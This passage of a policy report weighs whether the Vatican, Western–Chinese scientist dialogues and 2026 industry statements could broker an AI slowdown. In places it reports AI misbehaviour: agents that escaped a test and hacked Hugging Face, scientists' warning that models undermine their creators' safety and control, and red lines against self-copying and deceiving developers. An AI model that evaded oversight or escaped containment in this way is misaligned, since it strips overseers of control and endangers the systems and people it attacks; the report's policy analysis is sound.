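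The remark applies to the Vatican's own record, since the Rome Call had principles but no institution to apply them. It also suggests a modest view of what the Holy See can do. Engineers would have to write a standard for pausing a training run, inspectors would need access to data centres, and courts usually decide on remedies for harm. Leo wanted "effective international institutions" for this work, and he did not propose the Holy See as one of them in his five points.

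### The case for a papal mediator

Others think the Vatican should do more. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who has advised it, told the National Catholic Register that the Church "might be the only institution in the world" that could lead the moral discussion on AI. He said no other religion is big enough or has a central authority. The article adds that the Holy See has no investments in AI to protect. Terms for a pause might therefore get a fairer hearing if the Pope proposed them than they did when Anthropic proposed them.

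The Church's size and central authority help a pope reach a large audience, but AI executives, unlike the juntas in the Beagle dispute, do not have to answer to a Catholic public. The Holy See would instead have to rely on its lack of a commercial stake and its diplomats' discretion.

Will Jones, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work with religions, pointed to the Vatican's efforts against nuclear proliferation and human cloning as examples of successful cooperation. The cloning effort is a weaker precedent than it sounds. In the early 2000s almost every government wanted to ban cloning to produce a baby, and France and Germany proposed a UN treaty banning only that. The Holy See, the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to ban cloning embryos for research as well. Neither side gave way, and in March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration,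 which passed 84 to 34 with 37 abstentions.

The Holy See had a serious moral reason to oppose the narrower treaty, which it believed would permit the destruction of human embryos. But its opposition helped prevent an agreement that was within reach. A mediator on AI might have to help companies reach a narrow deal on self-improvement that did nothing about autonomous weapons or lost jobs, and a pope could find such a deal hard to sponsor.

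Private talks between a few companies would also leave everyone else out. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told The New York Times that she often encounters the view in Silicon Valley that only a few hundred people now matter, namely those who build frontier models and the politicians who could regulate them. She called the encyclical "a direct rebuttal to that worldview". If the Pope then hosted secret negotiations among some of those same people, he would have to justify them to everyone who was not invited.

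Wiaterek has worked out more fully what the Vatican could do, though between the United States and China rather than between companies. Her essay sets out three scenarios, two of which use the Pontifical Academy of Sciences:

| Scenario | Intended result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The Academy holds a study day or week for leading American and Chinese scientists | A joint report on AI risks and how each side sees them | Little influence on national policy, and contact may end with the event |
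| The Academy hosts a regular forum, for example every six months | A lasting channel for sharing forecasts and safety concerns | Scientists must keep coming when relations are tense, and officials and companies may ignore them |
| Pope Leo hosts American and Chinese officials | A binding agreement to de-escalate the AI race | Both governments must want it, companies make some of the key decisions, and the Vatican cannot enforce it |

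Wiaterek thinks governments may dismiss the official talks as idealistic unless the scientists' meetings come first. That order makes sense but takes time. Green said planners at technology companies used to look three years ahead and now look 18 or even 12 months ahead. A forum that meets every six months would meet only two or three times in that period.

The study week would be the easiest to arrange. The Academy held one on disarmament in 2010, and its members now include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. His membership gives the Vatican direct access to the head of a frontier developer. His membership does not seem to have slowed Google down, but nobody could expect it to do so on its own, because Hassabis would favour a pause only if every company and country joined.

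Experts interviewed by the Register suggested other forms of mediation, including talks between American and Chinese AI companies and quiet diplomacy by the Vatican. The advantage of quiet diplomacy is that an executive could tell a papal diplomat what the company would accept if its rivals did the same, without first announcing it to investors. If several executives gave similar answers, the diplomat could tell them so. In an assurance game, that might be enough to start a negotiation.

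### Whether Beijing and Washington would come

Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor who co-chairs Meta's Oversight Board, said the chances of meaningful international agreements on AI looked "very poor". Victor Gaetan, who writes about Vatican diplomacy, did not expect the encyclical to lead to mediation, and certainly not in 2026. He saw no evidence that the United States or China was interested in negotiating restraint, and found it hard to imagine anything short of a disaster that would make them do so.

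Charles Camosy, a theologian at the Catholic University of America, replied that Leo knows the difficulties and asks for cooperation because it is the best option, even if it is unlikely. He pointed out that Cold War rivals cooperated when they had to. Camosy gives a good reason to try, but he doesn't answer Gaetan, whose view fits the Vatican's own history. Samorè succeeded in 1978 because Argentina's government was looking for a way out, and Leo could not get Russia and Ukraine to negotiate when they were not looking for one.

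A better reply is that the Vatican could prepare for both governments to change their minds. If an AI accident frightened them, they would need a trusted place to meet and scientists who already knew one another. Wiaterek's first two scenarios could provide both.

China would still be harder to attract than the United States. It has had no diplomatic relations with the Holy See since 1951, and the Holy See recognises the government of Taiwan. Green told the Register that the United States was at least willing to listen to the Pope but that China was "absolutely not willing".

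The Vatican has had contact with China through its scientific academy as well as through diplomacy. In 2017 Huang Jiefu, a former Chinese deputy health minister, attended a conference on organ trafficking at the invitation of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Foreign doctors and ethicists protested that the invitation made China's transplant system look respectable. The Holy See and China reached an agreement on the appointment of Catholic bishops in 2018 and renewed it for four years in 2024.

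But that agreement gives Beijing some power over the Vatican. In April 2023 the Chinese authorities installed a bishop in Shanghai without the Pope's consent, and Francis accepted the appointment three months later. The Vatican needs Beijing's goodwill to run its dioceses in China, so as a mediator it would not be entirely independent of Beijing.

The Holy See has full diplomatic relations with the United States, and Vice President JD Vance is a Catholic convert. In a 2025 interview that Wiaterek quotes, Vance said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that he thought the Church was. But he also asked what would happen if America paused and China didn't. He welcomed the Church's guidance on the changes AI will bring but showed no willingness to slow AI down. He has since called the encyclical "profound".

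In April 2026, President Trump criticised Pope Leo's message on peace, and the Pope pushed back, according to the Associated Press (2026). Trump has also called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax". When reporters asked Leo in September what the United States and China should do to prevent a catastrophe, he answered that experts' concerns were not "fake news". The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) described this as an apparent rebuke of the president. Leo wanted political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations to consider together what might lie ahead.

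Samorè could scold the leaders of Argentina and Chile because both governments had asked the Vatican to mediate. Trump has not asked for mediation, and public criticism makes him less likely to do so. The quarrel might help the Vatican a little in Beijing, where officials could otherwise suspect a pope from Chicago of favouring Washington.

The Vatican could try to avoid both governments by working only with American companies. That would not satisfy Anthropic or Hassabis, who want a pause to extend beyond one country.

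### Borrowed respectability

Another objection is that the companies gain more from these meetings than the Church does. A developer that admits its product could be dangerous benefits from appearing beside a pope. The New York Times described the launch of the encyclical as a branded event, with yellow banners and an introductory video, at which Leo thanked Olah almost as if he were a head of state. The full headline of *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death.'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) added that Anthropic "was in the room". Within weeks, the company filed to sell shares to the public. The publicity was valuable even if Olah was entirely sincere.

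The Vatican's choice of partners could also harm it as a mediator. Samorè took care to treat both sides alike, but in May 2026 Leo shared a platform with one developer and none of its main competitors. Those competitors could reasonably wonder whether he favoured it. The October meeting created a different problem, because its co-host campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which the frontier developers are trying to build.

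Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago defended the invitation to Olah, saying that openness on both sides "can be the bridge" between the Church's wisdom and the people who build AI. The Vatican can hardly influence developers it refuses to meet. Olah also had to listen to the Pope's warnings about his industry, and he publicly admitted that its incentives were a problem. By July the Vatican's guests included staff from two of Anthropic's rivals, which weakens the charge of favouritism.

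These are good reasons to hold the meetings, but the companies have still given up nothing in return for the publicity. Even Olah's admission was convenient for Anthropic, which argues that competition prevents it from slowing down alone.

The Vatican could, for example, invite executives to share a platform with the Pope only if their companies all first made the same specific promise, such as admitting an outside evaluator by a certain date. A year later, it could ask them publicly whether they had kept it. Some companies might refuse to come, which would give the Vatican a better idea of which ones wanted restraint and which wanted publicity.

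## Dialogues between Western and Chinese AI scientists

Some of what Wiaterek wants the Vatican to host already happens elsewhere. Since October 2023, leading AI scientists from China and the West have met five times at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the closest present-day counterpart to Pugwash. The participants drew a similar comparison in a statement they signed at their second meeting, which recalled how scientists and governments had worked together to avert a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War.

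### Five meetings and their funding

Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings with local partners. It grew out of the research group FAR.AI and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

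The grants on public record are small. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* lists a grant for operating expenses from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy whose main donors include Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. Pugwash damaged its reputation for neutrality by taking money from a businessman who did not profit from the arms race, so even an indirect link to a frontier developer could be awkward.

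At a typical meeting, according to the organisers' page, IDAIS, the scientists discuss technical risks and possible rules, turn the discussion into a statement and sign it. In Beijing and Shanghai they then presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and in Venice to a group of policymakers. Pugwash participants, by contrast, were not to reveal who had said what. A signed statement gives officials something to cite, but everyone who signs, including people who work for the Chinese state, has to be willing to defend it in public.

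| Meeting | Main concern | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development | Registration and outside audits of advanced models, procedures for shutting down unsafe ones |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
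| Venice, September 2024 | Lack of international preparation | Emergency agreements between countries, proof of safety from developers, money for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Models that deceive people | Compulsory safety tests, limits that an international body helps to verify, research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists using AI | Tests before release, delays for dangerous models, checks on users, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

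### From banning abilities to preventing misuse

The Beijing list would have restrained developers the most, because it ruled out recursive self-improvement. In Venice the scientists added a way to enforce it. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross such red lines, and countries could refuse market access to anyone who ignored global standards. Only governments could impose that penalty, and there is no sign that any has.

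Sixteen months after the Beijing list, several of the same scientists declared in Shanghai that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". By the scientists' account, developers had crossed the list's line on deception or come very close to it. There is no public evidence that any developer withdrew a model as a result.

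The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in Chinese and English, is mostly about attackers outside the AI companies. The scientists expected people with few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put these in a "legal compact" instead of relying only on voluntary promises. Defenders could use the delay to repair flaws that the new model can find. The delay matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

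The change of subject makes political sense. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have these tools, so working together to prevent that is closer to an assurance game than the race for the best model is. The London proposals would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but they wouldn't do much to slow the race, because a company that delays a release can still use the model in-house to build the next one.

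They also put off discussing the loss of human control over AI. In July 2026, three months after the meeting, an autonomous swarm of 700 of OpenAI's own agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

### Who attends

The scientists who went to Pugwash in the 1960s often advised the governments that owned the weapons. Bengio and Russell also advise governments, but private companies own most frontier AI, and neither man directs the work at one of them. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in talks with Chinese experts, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that there is "no state monopoly on AI".

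The Chinese participants have closer ties to their country's companies. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the developer StepFun, signed the Shanghai statement. On the American side, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic who also has a post at New York University, signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed any of the first four statements.

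Pugwash began with a similar imbalance, which eased when people close to Western governments started to attend. IDAIS would need a comparable change among American developers before it could carry offers between companies.

Academics also have less access to the technology than the Cold War physicists did, many of whom had helped design the weapons they discussed. A professor today may know nothing about a model that a company has not released. At a 2026 event described by Tsinghua I-AIIG, Song Haitao argued that working more closely with industry would give scientists access to frontier systems and computing power.

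A related meeting in Singapore has a stronger connection to the companies. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists all four IDAIS founders on the meeting's steering committee, alongside Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American developers. According to China Daily, Meserole had earlier helped to start a separate dialogue with Chinese security experts while at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. A person whom both groups know could be very useful to a broker. But the contributors in Singapore spoke only for themselves, so Meserole's presence did not commit any company to anything.

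### The security experts' channel

The dialogue that Meserole helped to start is older and less publicized than IDAIS. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run it since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds up to June 2026. The two sides have met in neutral countries with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

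Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, described himself in Brookings (2025) as the head of the American delegation. People like him are more like the well-connected delegates of Pugwash's later years than most AI professors are. The drawback, according to China-US Focus, is that most participants in the unofficial AI talks of recent years have come from foreign policy and the military, with few technical experts or people from industry.

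Much of the work has been on vocabulary. The group published a shared glossary in August 2024. In Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants discussed what each side means by "loss of control" and worked through hypothetical crises, according to Tsinghua CISS (2025).

Without shared definitions, each side could interpret the same agreement differently. Suppose developers in both countries agree to pause if anyone loses control of a model. One side may think this has happened when a model copies itself to another computer without permission, and the other only when nobody can shut the model down. The first would then stop and accuse the second of cheating, though both believed they were keeping the agreement. Anthropic's demand that everyone stop under the same conditions cannot work until the parties agree on what those conditions mean.

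Edelman says the attraction for governments is "total deniability", since they can adopt an idea from the talks or walk away from it. He also says the talks rest on mutual interest, not trust.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, also convenes Track II talks, according to Singer and Munga (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Another dialogue, on the digital economy, was in session on the day in October 2025 when Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In its joint text, both delegations accepted that no country could deal alone with the systemic risks of AI (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026).

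### The academies and Pugwash

The Royal Society provided the venue for the London dialogue. It also helped review the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks that Bengio chairs. In March 2025, the US National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a study partly about the danger of biological weapons. The Chinese Academy of Sciences takes part through its Institute of Automation, a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Zhao describes this network as a platform for cooperating with AI safety institutions abroad.

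In these activities, the academies hosted, reviewed and advised, but they did not ask rival developers for promises the way the US academy had asked biologists in 1974. Pugwash went somewhat further by helping to organise the Castel Gandolfo assembly, whose participants asked for ways to coordinate a slowdown.

### Looking for effects

The Chinese association is the most visible product of these contacts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to years of effort by Chinese AI figures, some of whom had become active in international forums, including the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The association gives foreign scientists a group to talk to, but it doesn't control the companies.

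The strongest evidence that the dialogues influenced a developer comes from Zhipu. Its chief executive signed the Beijing list in March 2024. That May, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to set limits on unacceptable risk. The scientists may have made it easier for Zhipu to sign. But the British and South Korean governments had organised the commitments, and the other 15 companies signed without any connection to the Beijing signing, so the summit is enough to explain Zhipu's decision. No developer has publicly credited a change in its rules to any of these dialogues.

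Several ideas from the talks resemble later official agreements:

- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had been discussing AI and national security for five years. But the American government had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, and Sun describes the leaders' agreement without crediting the unofficial talks. The Dubai meeting then built on the leaders' words, so the influence there ran from the governments to the experts.
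- In June 2026 Sun proposed extending the principle to other strategic weapons. That November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Red Cross and dozens of governments had been asking for human control of weapons for years.
- Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague, recommended better communication about AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. By November both were on the agenda for official talks in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

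The last match is the closest, but like Pugwash's claim to have inspired a Soviet proposal in 1962, it doesn't establish influence, because similar ideas may have a common source. After the Hugging Face attack, either government could have concluded without a scholar's advice that an alert system might be useful.

There is stronger evidence that the unofficial channels can outlast political trouble. American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass of Brookings called it "shambolic", and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says it stalled because the political and technical delegates did not match. By September 2026, the two governments had gone more than two years without another round (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua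 group both kept meeting during that time.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*), and in September they agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The unofficial talks kept experts acquainted until the politicians were ready. There is no public record of anyone using these talks to calm an AI emergency.

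### Suspicion, borders and secrets

Chinese participants have limited freedom to disagree with their government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three of the first four statements, and an expert from a research institute under the industry ministry signed in Shanghai. They are unlikely to endorse anything Beijing opposes. But their ties to the government also make it more likely that officials hear what they learned, as with the Soviet delegates at Pugwash. Tsinghua published the London statement in full, including its warning about loss of control, so Chinese scientists are evidently allowed to speak about that subject.

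A slowdown is harder to discuss because China is slightly behind. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. They also quote Amodei's September essay, which called for a slower pace but said that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". A Chinese scientist who recommends restraint at home can expect critics to call it an American plan to stay ahead.

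American export controls give that suspicion some support. In 2025 the United States restricted technology exports to Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The leaders of both had signed IDAIS statements. The restrictions allow conversation and exempt published research, but an American who gave either institution unpublished technical help might need a licence. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new limits on AI chips were straining relations again in November 2026.

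Travel is easier to manage. The United States has restricted visas for Chinese researchers with military links since 2020, but none of the five IDAIS meetings took place there, and Brookings and Tsinghua meet in neutral countries. An American developer's staff still have to be willing to go, and their employer has to let them.

Employers have reason to hesitate. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, and called this form of copying distillation. China called the accusation groundless. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials defend the official talks partly for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send people who know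 very little about either.

Sharing safety knowledge can be dangerous. A thorough test of whether a model can break into a power grid, for example, contains a good deal of information about how to do it. The London scientists avoided part of this problem by asking each leading country to build its own capacity to test models, so that neither would have to show its systems to the other. Each country would then have to trust the other's test results, a problem that the sealed seismic stations of 1962 were meant to solve.

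## The slowdown statements of 2026 and who brought the companies together

The scientists who met in Beijing and London could only ask developers for restraint. In 2026 the developers' own leaders and staff began to ask for a slower pace. By the end of September, executives of five developers and the chip-maker Nvidia had signed a joint document on safety, but it did not oblige any of them to slow down.

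### Appeals from outside

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking developers to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, but none did. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. But two months later, all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". TIME called it the industry leaders' most unified statement yet on the subject. Rivals could easily sign it together because it didn't require them to do anything.

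The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. It called for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the technology would be safe and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised the Vatican on AI, and Johnnie Moore, an American evangelical leader. No head of a frontier developer signed. The academies set similar conditions for edited embryos in 2015. Both sets of conditions are weak because nobody has the authority to announce that the public has agreed.

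### The employees' statement of July

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. By early August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

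The statement had far more support at some companies than at others. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a count from the first evening that used LinkedIn for the number of employees, so the rates are rough:

| Employer | Employees (rounded) | Signatures | Signatures per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,600 | 546 | 98 |
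| OpenAI | 10,500 | 350 | 33 |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 10,200 | 199 | 19 |

Anthropic therefore supplied half of these signatures, though it had about a fifth of the employees. A number of Meta staff also signed, but hardly anyone from xAI did. The seniority of the signatories matters more than their number. They included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

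Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The rivals' staff therefore had outside help in agreeing on a text, but it came from advocacy groups in their own field.

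A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had made OpenAI pause training. The breach clearly alarmed the people who signed. But employees of rival companies probably could not have drafted a joint statement and collected more than a thousand names in seven days, so the breach may have added support to an effort that was already under way.

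John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers might need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone is worried, everyone knows that the others are, and everyone knows that the others know. It is much of what developers lack in an assurance game, where each would pause if it expected the rest to.

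But the signatories had told their rivals only that they might want to slow down one day, and had not asked any company to do so now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it when the time came.

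They addressed their request to a government that had shown that summer it could hold models back. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Experts told her that the developers wanted neutral guidance backed by a government, so that someone could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A church or an academy could help write such rules but could not enforce them. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed the statement and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*).

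### A resignation and an essay

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he feared AI could cause human extinction and that public attention to the risk surged after his post. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

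Three days later Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote on social media that they agreed. Murphy (2026) reported Altman's and Musk's endorsements the same day in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

The executives answered Amodei in separate posts, so nobody had to negotiate a common text. This made agreement quick, but it also left them free to mean different things by it. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes the four companies as endorsing "a potential pause", but Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had done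 so.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face breach, and he urged every developer to act as if the accident had happened to it. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

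Coxon's resignation is not among these reasons, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) noted how closely the essay followed it. The essay runs to 3,800 words and sets out a three-step plan, so Amodei had probably begun it before 9 September. The resignation may have affected when he published it and certainly gave his rivals a reason to answer quickly.

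### Amodei's ladder

The first step in Amodei's plan, which a company can take alone, is for each developer to give outside evaluators lasting access to its work. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not anyone followed. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast unchecked AI progress may go. He accepted that this would need government support, partly for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

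For the third step he described several possible agreements, which Huamani and Chan list from the easiest to the hardest:

- A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
- Tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly run through a global standards body.
- A "speed limit" on AI systems that can develop improved versions of themselves.

The companies lose little under the ban on dangerous uses, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Tests before release would take some time and reveal something about the models. Only the speed limit restricts the race itself. Amodei compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent, and argued that going "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

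That is true only if the other side obeys the limit too. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model's abilities double every four months without the limit and every eight months with it. After a year, a developer that secretly ignored the limit would have a model eight times as capable as when it started, while one that obeyed would have a model about 2.8 times as capable. If an inspector caught the violation after two months, the violator would be only about 19% ahead. The speed limit therefore depends on the evaluators in Amodei's first step.

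Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it too, a step that requires no agreement with rivals. He welcomed federal safety standards but said the company did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before acting. Later that month, he also postponed OpenAI's public share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". In the same period, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

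### Resistance in Washington

President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. His adviser David Sacks had repeatedly dismissed the push for regulation as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead.

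That is a reasonable objection to having the leaders convene a slowdown. If everyone slows down equally, the companies keep their current ranking, and Anthropic was expected to seek a valuation of about $2 trillion that month. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Amodei was sincere but said the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". A broker with no commercial stake could have helped by proposing terms that gave smaller companies some protection.

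But Trump's concern was American dominance in AI, and a neutral broker would not have removed that concern. Share prices also dipped on the Monday after the essay, as investors considered how slower AI would affect economic growth. With elections seven weeks away, Trump had obvious reasons to dislike the idea.

Trump also had reasons to act. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September found that 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development and 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Communities across the country were objecting to new data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he had the executives to lunch at the White House on 29 September, then took reporters' questions on the driveway with them standing behind him.

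### The White House Accord

The document that came out of the lunch was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six who signed with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

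- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But none of the four layers limits how fast anyone may develop AI. According to the text in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is nearly the opposite of a pause, in which each company's promise depends on what the others do.

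Huang's signature could have been important for enforcement, because Nvidia sells the chips that the other signatories need. Withholding chips from a company that broke its word could be a real penalty, but the four layers do not include one.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it created no legal duties. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord could satisfy both men because it mentions possible future laws without committing anyone to them. Two months later, in the second part of his essay, Amodei set out principles for legislation.

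The White House had brought these rivals together before, in July 2023, when President Biden's administration obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, that were meant to ensure their products were safe before release, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). Those promises did not prevent the break-ins of 2026. A government can convene executives at short notice because they need its permits, contracts and goodwill, but what it asks of them depends on its own aims. Trump wanted faster construction of data centres, and Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports him.

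Stan reported that AI companies have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. These auditors would fill the third layer. The accord left common standards to be worked out at the companies' regular meetings, so some auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

### Evaluators with office badges

The most concrete promise in the September statements is to embed evaluators in the companies. Amodei wanted them to have desks, badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. This would be a much stronger inspection than the one American companies faced in South Africa, where the consulting firm that graded them relied mostly on questionnaires they filled in themselves.

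The bank supervisors Amodei took as his model work for a public authority that can fine or close a bank. An evaluator such as METR needs a company's consent to work on site and cannot order it to do anything.

METR's independence is also in dispute. Olson writes that critics point to a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and that competitors might therefore refuse to accept METR. Many safety organisations employ former staff of the developers they study and use free access to their models. Cyrus Eaton's money caused Pugwash similar trouble, though Eaton did not make nuclear weapons. A moral institution could help by choosing or paying evaluators, without having to read code.

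METR also knows OpenAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, because it investigated the Hugging Face breach there. If the two companies promised each other to keep to a speed limit and both let METR in, it could examine both companies.

Commercial secrecy could then become a serious problem. A company may fairly treat its training schedule and chip use as trade secrets, but rivals would need to know both. As the evaluator, METR could avoid this by publishing only whether each company had stayed within the limit, but rivals would then have to trust its judgement without seeing the evidence.

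### Whether moral institutions played any part

The known organisers of the 2026 statements were two non-profits, the companies and the White House. The most obvious causes were a hacking incident, a colleague's resignation, signs that AI was speeding up its own development, and an approaching election. Churches and academies do not appear to have been involved.

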